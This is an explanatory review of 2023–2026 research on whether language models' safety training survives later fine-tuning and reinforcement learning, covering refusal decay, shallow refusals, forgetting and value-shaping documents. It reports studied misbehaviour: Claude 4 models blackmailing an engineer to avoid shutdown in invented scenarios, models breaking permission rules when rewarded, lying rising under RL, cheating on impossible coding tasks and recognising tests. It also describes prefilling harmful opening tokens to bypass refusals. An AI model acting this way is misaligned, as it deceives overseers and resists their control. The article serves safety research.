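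A second task, in which the model sets the dose of a blood thinner, offers a partial test. The researchers started from the original model and varied a bonus for questions that reduce uncertainty about the patient's state. Without the bonus, the model's questions per case fell from 2.76 to 1.40. With a moderate bonus it asked 2.67, and with the largest it asked 4.10, more than the best possible strategy requires. The amount of questioning depended on the reward, as expected under pushing-out. If questions had disappeared only through side effects of other updates, changing the bonus would have mattered much less.

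In the refill task, however, a bonus as large as the largest one in the dosing task only delayed the loss. At an early checkpoint, the model trained with the bonus scored 0.205 on high-risk patients, while the model trained without it had already fallen to −0.007. By the end, the model with the bonus had dropped to 0.043 and asked 1.6 questions per case. Murphy and Saenz warn that the right size of bonus depends on the task, so this one may have been too small to offset the penalty for asking a question. A run without that penalty would separate the two explanations more cleanly, but every task in the study includes one.

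The refill result comes from one training run, and seven high-risk cases are too few for a precise estimate. The evidence that questioning fell is stronger. In a third task, diagnosing chest and abdominal pain, outcome-only RL cut the number of questions from 2.5 to about 1.8, averaged over three training runs.

A common measurement would have missed the loss. The researchers sampled 12 attempts per patient and counted a case as covered if at least one attempt came within 0.03 of the best possible reward. By that measure, the refill model covered all the high-risk cases before and after RL. Murphy and Saenz regard the later figure as an artifact, because a model that usually stops too early will still succeed in some of its 12 attempts.

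The researchers also left safety-relevant examples out of the supervised stage. In the diagnosis task, a model warmed up without any high-risk examples never chose emergency treatment in the sampled dialogues. With 30% of those examples kept, it did so in 21% of them. That model had a good average reward of 0.337 but scored −0.285 on high-risk patients. RL with the question bonus then raised the high-risk score to 0.092, but the share of high-risk cases with at least one near-optimal attempt fell from 100% to 14%. Although the reward after the warmup was correct, it did not restore what the missing examples would have taught.

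### When breaking the rules pays

The pressure is stronger when the task reward favors the violation itself. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* compares a starting model with two copies, one trained on task rewards alone and the other with verifiable rewards for staying within its permissions. On tasks with restricted permissions, the starting model finished the work safely in 72.9% of 48 attempts, the copy trained on task rewards alone in 25.0%, and the safety-trained copy in 91.7%. The safety-trained copy also used extra resources when its permissions allowed them, so it had not simply learned to avoid them. The drop under task rewards alone is not decay as defined here, because that training rewards the forbidden act.

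Rewarding a prohibited action can quickly reverse learned conduct. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes small neural networks, not language models, that first learned to prefer acceptable conduct over an action that served the task but broke a rule. They then trained in a sandbox that pushed them toward the rule-breaking action. Before the sandbox phase, their probability of a violation was below 1%. In networks that received none of the earlier training data during that phase, the probability passed 99% within five exposures to each situation, at every learning rate tested. Networks that kept receiving all of the earlier data hardly changed.

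Training in the opposite order also had a lasting effect. Some networks that went through the sandbox first still broke the rule about 10% of the time after ten times as much training in good conduct. Language models have far more parameters and far more varied training, so these speeds don't carry over to them. But the result suggests that long stability under neutral training is not good evidence that a behavior could withstand a reward against it.

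### Character training and harmless prompts

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used a control to separate these two conditions. They gave the open model gpt-oss-20b character training, which teaches a model to follow a written set of rules, in this case including rules on honesty and avoiding harm. The training used synthetic documents, then supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then RL with a judge that scored how well each answer followed the rules. In the main experiment, further RL directly rewarded harmful answers to disguised requests. The character-trained models soon learned to give these answers, though more slowly than the original model.

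The benign-prompt control replaced the disguised harmful requests with harmless and borderline prompts and left the rest of the 60-step run unchanged. Before this run, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to almost none of the disguised test requests, compared with 8.1% for the original gpt-oss-20b. Afterward, the character-trained models' rate had risen only to about the original model's level, and they still refused nearly all undisguised harmful requests.

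This loss is small in absolute terms, but retention was close to zero, because character training had cut the rate from about 8% to almost nothing and the harmless run brought it back up. A comparison in Plaut's style would also need the original model after the same 60 steps, but Khursheed and colleagues ran the control only on character-trained models. They did a single run for each combination of model, starting point and reward.

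The control did not withdraw safety training completely either. Undisguised harmful requests stayed in the mixture, and under the helpfulness reward the model lost points for answering them, so its continued refusal of such requests is not evidence that refusal lasts without training. The mixture also kept harmless and borderline prompts in the disguised form, and the model was rewarded for answering most of these fully. The models may have learned from them to answer disguised prompts in general, including harmful ones. That would mean a new habit pushed out the safe behavior, whereas simple fading would predict a loss even without such prompts.

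Honesty behaved differently from refusals. The synthetic documents and SFT reduced lying on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs, but lying rose almost to its original level during the RL stage that scored answers against the rules. Including a reward for honesty in a training mixture doesn't guarantee that earlier gains in honesty last. In another control, 50 steps of RL on ordinary bug-fixing tasks also raised the rate of lying.

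### What stopped, what replaced it, and for how long

| Study | What stopped | What replaced it | Length of the later stage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut | Preference pairs for safety | Preference pairs for helpfulness | One pass through the pairs | 84% of the safety gain remained |
| Murphy and Saenz | Demonstrations of careful questioning | RL on decisions, with a price per question | 60 steps | Questions fell from 2.8 to 1.3 |
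| Khursheed and colleagues, control | Rule-based SFT or RL (undisguised harmful requests stayed) | RL on mostly harmless prompts | 60 steps | Disguised requests: back to about the original level; undisguised: still refused |
| *Alignment by Socialization* | Training in good conduct, without replay | Sandbox that favors the task action | Under five exposures per situation | Almost complete reversal |

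This pattern depends more on what replaces the safety training than on how long the later training lasts. Murphy and Saenz's refill model and Khursheed and colleagues' models each trained for 60 steps, but the refill model's questioning fell below its level before the warmup, so its retention would be negative by Plaut's formula (with the original model as the baseline). The refill model's later training penalized the questions that the warmup had taught it to ask. In Plaut's experiment, the pairs rarely penalized useful caution, and most of that caution lasted.

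This comparison is rough because the studies also differ in the model, the kind of safe behavior, and how firmly the model had learned it. The best test of fading would replace all safety training with tasks as neutral as algebra, and none of the studies did that. Their runs were also too short for such a test. Plaut's whole set of experiments took about 400 GPU-days, while Reflection AI's main RL run for its agentic expert took nearly 300,000. A slow loss that would matter over four weeks of training could easily go undetected in 60 steps.

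## Why harmless fine-tuning data weakens refusals

A chat model's safe behavior can decay after further training on harmless data, so that it starts answering harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed this in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, which rarely gave harmful answers beforehand. Researchers have proposed several causes, and they disagree about how much of the safe behavior is really gone.

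### The 2023 experiments

The researchers ran SFT for one pass through each of the Alpaca and Dolly instruction sets. For Llama they kept Meta's recommended settings, including a batch size of 128, at which a pass through Alpaca's roughly 52,000 examples takes only about 400 updates. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

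| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, which the researchers also used in testing. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals substantially but did not eliminate them. In the same study, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%, so training on harmful examples does far more damage than training on harmless data.

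Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally reduced safety more. Extra passes through the data did not always do so, probably because an overfitted model also gets worse at writing harmful answers. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the topics consistently affected more than others. The original safety data may have covered these topics less well, or pretraining text may treat them differently.

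Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes. One was catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what earlier training taught. The other was that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, so training a model to be more helpful makes it less inclined to refuse. These correspond roughly to the fading and pushing-out hypotheses, and the 2023 results are consistent with both.

### Newer models

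Newer models show the same effect, though not uniformly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, and its safety score from a reward model fell from about 5 to below 1. However, Vishnubhotla and colleagues' two 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began.

Specialized models also tend to be less safe than the general models they come from. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenThinker-7B, a version of the safety-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on long reasoning examples, gave harmful answers to 43% of the prompts in JailbreakBench, a public test set. The rate for a medical version of Llama 3 was 66%.

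The clearest contrast between models comes from an earlier paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, in which Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT on the same three harmless tasks. Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on dialogue summaries and to 15.4% after database queries, but only to 3.3% after grade-school mathematics. Gemma's rate started at 1.8% and ended between 2.0% and 2.9% on all three. Any explanation of the damage to Llama therefore has to allow for the small effect of the same training on Gemma.

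### Refusals that depend on the opening words

The 2024 paper argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96% of the harmful test prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Pretraining alone teaches a model to continue such an opening safely, because a refusal is what naturally follows it in English. Qi and colleagues showed this by making pretrained models with no safety training begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the pretrained Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the pretrained Gemma.

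So safety training can succeed by teaching little more than an opening phrase. When the researchers compared the chat models with their pretrained versions token by token along harmful answers, the two versions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give harmful content 42% of the time when the researchers wrote the first five tokens of a harmful answer for it.

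Ordinary training methods do little to correct this. In SFT, people write the example answers, and they don't naturally write one that starts by helping with a crime and then stops. In RL, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful opening for the grader to penalize.

If refusing depends on the opening words of the model's response, harmless data could weaken it quickly. Answers to ordinary requests start with the answer, so every example trains the model to begin by complying. This is closer to overwriting than to decay from disuse, because the data teaches a general habit that conflicts with refusing.

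The researchers tested the idea by limiting how much fine-tuning could change the opening tokens. At each position in the answer, they multiplied the usual training signal by a weight

w = 2σ(β · ln(p₀/p)),

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gave the example's token, p is the current model's probability for it, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β sets how tight the limit is. Training starts with p equal to p₀, so the weight is 1 and fine-tuning proceeds as usual. Suppose the token has become ten times as likely. With β = 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens, the weight drops to 0.02 and learning at that position almost stops. With β = 0.1, the value from the sixth token on, it is still 0.89. (The first token had β = 0.5, which gives 0.48.)

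With this limit, Llama's rate of harmful answers was 3.2% after both the dialogue and database tasks, compared with 23.4% and 15.4% without it. The model learned the tasks almost as well, scoring 50.1 against 51.7 on summaries and 98.5 against 99.1 on database queries. The limit barely restricted changes to later tokens, so the result is good evidence that changes to the opening tokens caused most of the safety loss in Llama. Mathematics accuracy fell more, from 41.7% to 37.4%, although training on mathematics had reduced safety little even without the limit.

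In a second experiment, the researchers made the refusals deeper by fine-tuning Llama on 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions. When they again supplied five harmful tokens, the model continued harmfully only 2.8% of the time. It also lost less safety than the original model in later harmless fine-tuning, though harmful fine-tuning data could still undo its refusals.

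Gemma's safety training was also concentrated in the first tokens, and 96.7% of its refusals opened with the same phrase, yet fine-tuning on harmless data barely affected its refusals. Shallow refusals therefore seem to make the loss possible but not inevitable. How shallow they are also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of DPO suppressed the text of unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. This made the models more resistant to attacks that supply the start of an answer, but that test doesn't measure whether refusals survive fine-tuning.

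### New data that resembles the safety data

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* proposes that refusals break more easily when the fine-tuning data resembles the safety data used to train them. In that case, the safety data covers only a narrow region, which later training on similar material can overwrite.

Testing this requires control over the safety data, which developers don't publish, so the researchers built their own chat models from the pretrained Llama 2. They used 52,000 ordinary conversations and some or all of about 7,700 harmful prompts with safe answers. They measured how similar each safety example was to the later task by comparing the internal activations the two produced in a chat model without safety training. For each task, they selected the most similar safety examples, the least similar, or a random set, and trained a separate model on each selection.

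After harmless fine-tuning on Alpaca or on dialogue summaries, models gave fewer harmful answers when their safety data was least similar to the fine-tuning data than when it was most similar. The difference appeared in all eight comparisons across the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and ranged from 3 to 10 percentage points. With a few hundred test prompts, a single gap of 3 to 5 points could be chance, but eight gaps in the same direction are unlikely to be a coincidence.

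Similarity nevertheless explains only a small part of the damage. The 7-billion-parameter models trained on 5,000 safety examples initially gave harmful answers to about 7% of the test prompts. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised this to 45% for the model with the most similar safety data and 40% for the one with the least similar. In three of the four Alpaca comparisons, randomly chosen safety data also held up worse than the most similar data, which the theory does not predict.

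The amount of safety data mattered more. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter results for random subsets and for the full set. Retention is calculated with Plaut's method, and the baseline is the model trained without safety data and then given the same fine-tuning.

| Safety examples | Harmful answers before | After Alpaca | Retention | After dialogue summaries | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
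| None | 63% | 55% | – | 56% | – |
| 1,000 | 22% | 56% | About 0% | 49% | 21% |
| 5,000 | 7% | 41% | 29% | 37% | 39% |
| About 7,700 | 3% | 32% | 44% | 30% | 50% |

A model trained on 1,000 safety examples looked fairly safe at first, but after fine-tuning on Alpaca it was no safer than one that had never seen any. Even training on the full set kept only about half of its effect, compared with the 84% that Plaut found for DPO on tool-use tasks. These models learned to refuse from a few thousand SFT examples, so production models with long safety training may keep more of that effect.

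### Drift toward harmful parameters

Wang and colleagues studied how a model's parameters move during harmless fine-tuning. They first made two altered copies of each starting model, one trained with DPO on safety preferences and one with SFT on harmful answers. They then subtracted the starting parameters from those of each copy to get two reference directions, which they call safety and danger. As a check, they moved the starting model's parameters along each direction, and found that it became steadily less safe as they moved it further in the danger direction and safer when they moved it in the safety direction.

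During ordinary fine-tuning, they computed the distance moved along a direction V after t updates as

p(t) = ⟨θₜ − θ₀, V/‖V‖⟩,

where θₜ are the current parameters and θ₀ the starting ones. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which counts only the part of the movement that points along V. As Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, it moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction.

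Safety did not fall in proportion to this movement. The safety rating fell only from 5 to 4 while the danger distance rose from 0 to about 6, then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed. Wang and colleagues take this as support for the idea of a safety basin, a region around the original parameters within which a model stays safe and outside which it quickly becomes unsafe. If that is right, a developer who tests a model early in a run and finds little change has learned little about how it will behave at the end. This pattern fits the fading hypothesis, although the loss is sudden rather than gradual.

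However, the danger direction may not isolate harm. Both it and the Dolly fine-tuning come from SFT on questions and full answers, so some of the shared movement could reflect learning to answer directly in the style of such data. The safety direction came from a different method, DPO, which may partly explain why SFT moved the model so little along it. A third direction, built by SFT on harmless answers from another dataset, would help separate harm from the effects of the method.

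The same study finds that some harmless examples contribute more to the drift than others, and that training on the largest contributors does the most damage. Filters for toxic content don't remove these examples because they look harmless. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* reports that small sets of closely similar examples did more damage than sets chosen for their resemblance to harmful data, perhaps because the model fits a narrow pattern too closely. A developer therefore can't judge the risk of a fine-tuning set by checking each example for harmful content.

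### A pull back toward pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, trace the fragility to the small size of safety training next to pretraining. A model that predicts a dataset well can also compress it into fewer bits, so they measure how well a model fits a dataset by how well it compresses it. Their theorem considers a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a much smaller one D₂ (safety training) and a small disturbance D₃ (later fine-tuning). As D₃ grows, the model's fit to both earlier datasets worsens, and the rate at which it worsens is inversely proportional to each dataset's size:

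|Dᵢ| × (loss of fit to Dᵢ) ≈ constant.

The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end. When they are pulled, the weaker spring, which represents the small dataset, stretches more. Beam was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. If its safety training had used 238 million tokens (an invented figure), then under the theorem the fit to the safety data would worsen roughly 100,000 times as fast as the fit to pretraining text.

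The theorem depends on strong assumptions. One is that the data has a particular statistical form, which the researchers call the theory's main limitation. Another is that the model compresses all three datasets together, whereas real training uses them one after another.

Their experiments show how easily a model returns to its earlier behavior. In one, they fine-tuned pretrained models and saved copies along the way. Training a later copy to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse, across all three models and three datasets. In another, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training were safer at first, but their safety fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

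The second experiment shows how quickly opposing data reverses safety training, but not what harmless data does. The claim that extra safe training backfires also conflicts with the similarity study, where more safety data helped a little even against deliberate reversal. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the full safety set gave harmful answers to 64% of test prompts, compared with 76% for the model trained on 1,000 random safety examples.

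The available figures suggest that harmless data causes partial reversion at most. Llama-2-7b-Chat gave harmful answers to 0.3% of prompts before fine-tuning on Alpaca and 16.1% after, roughly a quarter of the way back to the pretrained Llama 2's 68.6% on the same prompts. One result matches the theory's prediction about model size, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. In the similarity study, fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised the rate of harmful answers from 3% to 30% in the 7-billion-parameter model with the full safety set, and from 9% to 53% in the 13-billion-parameter one.

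### Why SFT forgets more than RL

All of these experiments fine-tuned models on answers that someone else wrote. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, RL damaged refusals far less than SFT did. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether RL also causes less forgetting in general, and why.

The researchers trained four instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one target task at a time. The target tasks were precise instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a number puzzle. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) runs used correct answers written by a larger Llama model, while the reinforcement learning (RL) runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0. The researchers then measured the average drop in accuracy on tasks the model had not trained on, including the other target tasks, competition mathematics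 and two safety sets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Model | Target task | SFT: gain on target | SFT: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain on target | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
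| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO barely reduced the models' performance on other tasks, and it often improved performance on the target task as much as SFT did, or more. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT, but the models then failed to reach the same accuracy on the target task.

The table gives limited evidence about refusals because it averages the two safety sets with three others. Both safety sets could fall by 6 points while the other three rose by 4, and the average would not change. The large drops under SFT are also hard to attribute to weaker refusals. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate in a test of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero. Such a model may well give meaningless answers to harmful prompts too, which is different from losing its refusals.

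The explanation is that SFT and RL with a KL penalty minimize KL divergence in opposite directions. SFT minimizes KL(q*‖q), which averages ln(q*/q) over answers from the ideal distribution q*. If the trained model almost never gives one of these answers, its probability q is tiny and the penalty is large, so training forces the model to cover that answer, even if that takes large changes. RL with a KL penalty minimizes KL(q‖q*), which averages over the model's own answers, so training mostly shifts probability among answers it already gives.

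Chen and colleagues illustrated this with bell curves. The ideal distribution had one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model also had two peaks, the RL objective moved the second onto the new task and left the first almost intact, while the SFT objective lost 12% of the overlap with the old peak. When the model had only one peak, RL caused slightly more forgetting than SFT (0.70 against 0.64). RL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did. RL's advantage therefore depends on the model being able to do some version of the task at the start.

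Three further comparisons suggest that RL causes less forgetting because it trains on fresh answers. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most cases. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm that doesn't compare each answer with its group, learned less but forgot roughly as little on two of the three tasks. Models trained with SFT forgot much less when they wrote a new set of answers at the start of each epoch and trained only on the correct ones.

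Chen and colleagues found that SFT on answers the model wrote once, before training, still caused severe forgetting. This seems to conflict with Fraser and colleagues' finding that a small Llama model stayed nearly as safe after training on its own answers. However, Fraser and colleagues measured harmfulness on general instructions, while Chen and colleagues kept only correct answers to narrow tasks and measured mostly capabilities. Training on a model's own answers may protect refusals better than it protects arithmetic, or narrow tasks may do more damage regardless of who writes the answers.

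The study also found evidence that on-policy training changes a model less than SFT does, which is an assumption behind the idea that it protects refusals on prompts it never includes. On MMLU, the KL divergence between the starting and final versions of the smallest Llama was 4.1 after GRPO and 48.4 after SFT. But across all runs, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so the size of the change doesn't fully determine how much a model forgets.

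### Erased or suppressed

When a model stops refusing harmful requests, training may have erased the refusal behavior, or other learned behaviors may be suppressing it. If it is only suppressed, a small intervention should restore it. Li and colleagues tested this on reasoning models, which had been trained on long worked solutions and gave harmful answers more often than ordinary chat models.

The researchers first tried adding reminders or examples of safe behavior to the prompt. This cut harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 33% to between 17% and 27% in an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. It also lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 88% to between 75% and 81%. The trade-off led them to suspect that reasoning and refusing compete with each other.

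To test that, they scored each connection in the network by its strength multiplied by the strength of the signal reaching it, once on reasoning problems and once on safety examples. They then deleted the connections that ranked high for reasoning but not for safety. The two models they tested gave clearly fewer harmful answers afterward, while deleting 20% of connections at random had no effect. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning training hides safe behavior without removing it.

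The researchers chose how much to delete based on results from JailbreakBench, and they used material from AdvBench to decide which connections to keep. They also tested on both benchmarks, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated.

A bigger problem is that the two models were not built on safety-trained models, as the paper notes, so they had no earlier refusal training for reasoning to hide. Any refusals that pruning restored must have come from pretraining or from the reasoning data. This fits the finding that a pretrained model gives mostly safe answers once it is given the first words of a refusal. The pruning therefore shows that a model can have an unused ability to refuse, but not that refusals taught by safety training survive later training.

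Research on chat models' activations also suggests that recognizing harm is separate from acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. From the activations at those markers, a simple classifier could tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and the distinction became clearer as the answer got longer. The activations at the answer's last token gave a much weaker signal. A model can thus continue a harmful answer while its activations indicate harm, so a drop in refusals need not mean that the model has stopped detecting harm.

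### What repair costs

Li and colleagues used their pruned models to build a repair method, SafeReAct. It trains a small set of added parameters on about every fifth layer so that the full model's activations on harmful prompts resemble those of its pruned copy, while its activations on reasoning problems stay the same. Training takes 300 updates on one GPU and needs harmful prompts but no example answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on SafeChain, a set of about 50,000 safe answers with long reasoning, which took more than ten times as much compute.

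| Model | Harmful answers: original | After SafeReAct | After SafeChain | Mathematics (GSM8K): original | After SafeReAct | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 33% | 0% | 27% | 88% | 87% | 63% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 45% | 1% | 8% | 92% | 91% | 71% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43% | 0% | 9% | 93% | 91% | 79% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 23% | 0% | 7% | 94% | 94% | 81% |

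On XSTest, which was not used to tune the method, the four models' rates of harmful answers fell from 8–27% to 2–5%. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose by at most two points, though the researchers counted only answers containing fixed refusal phrases, which misses partial refusals. On JailbreakBench, the medical model's rate of harmful answers fell from 66% to 6%, and its score on a medical exam dropped by three points.

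These results suggest that repair is easy, but they are weak evidence that the original safety training survives fine-tuning. OpenThinker-7B started from a safety-trained model and the R1-distilled models did not, yet the repair worked equally well on all of them. The models may have recovered quickly only because refusing is easy to teach to a model that learned most of what it needs in pretraining.

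A developer could therefore run a short repair after each round of capability training instead of keeping safety data in the mixture throughout. This is still upkeep, because the repair itself trains the model on harmful prompts. Someone also has to do it, and people who fine-tune an open model on harmless data may have no reason to suspect that it needs repair.

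## Whether values taught before reinforcement learning survive it

Models tend to revert toward what pretraining taught them, so teaching values before post-training begins might help. The usual method is to add synthetic documents, which are stories, articles and reports that a language model writes in the style of ordinary pretraining text. In 2026 several groups trained models on such documents, continued with other training, and measured how much of the effect remained. Their results range from lasting gains to gains that almost completely disappeared.

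### Documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs

*Alignment Pretraining* compares four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in what their training text contained about AI. One got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two got ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and misbehaved in the other's.

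The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI that is designing its successor can make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents described situations from 2,671 of the questions, which came from blog posts, podcasts and similar sources. No documents covered the other 1,503, which came from a textbook. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, such as making the successor secretly loyal to the AI's own values, before post-training.

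| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions covered by the documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT and preference tuning. Afterward, with a system prompt that asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model that had trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Its lead shrank from 36 points to 25, mostly because post-training improved the ordinary model. (The earlier scores came from a different prompt, so the comparison is rough.)

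This persistence is weak evidence about decay because the later training included about 150,000 safety examples in SFT and 26,000 in preference tuning. Even so, misalignment rose slightly after post-training in the model trained on the good documents. The researchers think this happened because the safety examples covered misuse and toxic content, while the documents covered deception and power-seeking. They did not test RL.

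Adding the documents late worked almost as well as adding them throughout. In one comparison after post-training, the model that got them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that got them only in the last 1% of training. A developer can therefore try the method on an existing pretrained model.

### OpenAI's RL run without safety data

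OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) applied the method to a larger model and followed it with RL. OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs, roughly 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of documents about misbehaving AIs. The third got no extra documents.

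Each version then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training and describes the resulting models as functionally helpful-only. All three versions scored about the same on graduate-level science questions and programming contests, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain differences in behavior.

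| Kind of test | Effect of the documents | Change during RL |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining* | Good documents best, bad documents worst, with smaller gaps than in the original study | Level or slightly down with good documents or none; up and then down with bad ones |
| Chat (seven tests) | Good and bad documents gave similar scores on five; both did at least as well as no documents | Up on all except blackmail |
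| Agentic (scheming and impossible coding tasks) | No significant difference on average | Varied between tests |

The chat tests cover much more than refusals. In one, the model writes the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations where models tend to deceive the user, and a second model checks the first model's reasoning for deception. Others measure how well the model follows the company's published rules for its models, whether it gives harmful advice, and how willing it is to remove oversight mechanisms. The agentic tests include coding problems that the model can pass only by cheating.

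The good and bad documents did have different effects on two of the chat tests. The model trained on the good documents behaved better in a scenario where it could blackmail someone who planned to replace it, but the model trained on the bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make alignment failures more salient to the model, so that it learns good conduct from RL more efficiently. Similarly, in *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs was less misaligned after post-training than the ordinary model.

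OpenAI built this experiment to study documents, but the version without documents is among the closest published tests of RL without safety data. It imitated OpenAI's production pipeline, removed safety training from both SFT and RL, and measured a wide range of behaviors throughout RL. Other comparisons lack at least one of these features. Jagadeesh and colleagues, for instance, do not state whether their standard RL mixture contained safety data.

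Nearly all the chat scores rose, which counts against the strong hypothesis that rewards for mathematics and code generally push out good behavior. One plausible reason for the rise is that a model that reasons better is also better at working out what a rule requires. Another is that RL strengthened good habits learned from the SFT examples. The models may also have become better at recognizing tests. OpenAI did not control for this, and test recognition increased during RLVR in Olmo 3.

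The experiment leaves the central question partly open because these models had never been through safety training, so they had no gains from it to lose. Safety data might have raised the same scores much further, but OpenAI did not train a fourth version with it in the RL mixture, so we cannot calculate how much worse the models were without it. None of the tests was a standard set of harmful requests, so the results are better evidence about honesty and rule-following than about refusals.

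### Persistence with upkeep at Anthropic

Anthropic reported a more favorable result in May 2026 in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026). The work began with a problem in the company's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in invented scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers think this happened mainly because nearly all of the safety training was chat without tools, so in agentic scenarios the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, including from science fiction. In a related sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

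To change what the model falls back on, the team generated documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. They added fictional stories in which AIs act admirably and often handle ordinary difficult conversations. A large, well-constructed set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. Documents also taught the constitution's content better than chat examples with the same information.

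The team then tested whether the gains lasted through RL, using four versions of a small Claude model.

| Version | Documents on the constitution | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | General chat and agentic data, with a little safety data |
| 2 | Yes | Same as version 1 |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality examples of harmless conduct |
| 4 | Yes | Answers to questions about the model's values and beliefs |

The advantage from the documents and the better SFT data persisted through RL, and alignment kept improving. But the RL environments were chosen because they target harmlessness, so the experiment can't show whether the values would have lasted without upkeep. The version without documents also improved, as one would expect from RL that rewards harmless behavior.

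Kutasov and colleagues also treat this result as evidence that capability training did not cause the blackmail. But RL on harmlessness tasks alone can hardly test whether capability tasks cause harm. OpenAI's run is more relevant because it used capability tasks and no safety data, and blackmail was the one chat test on which the models did not improve during RL.

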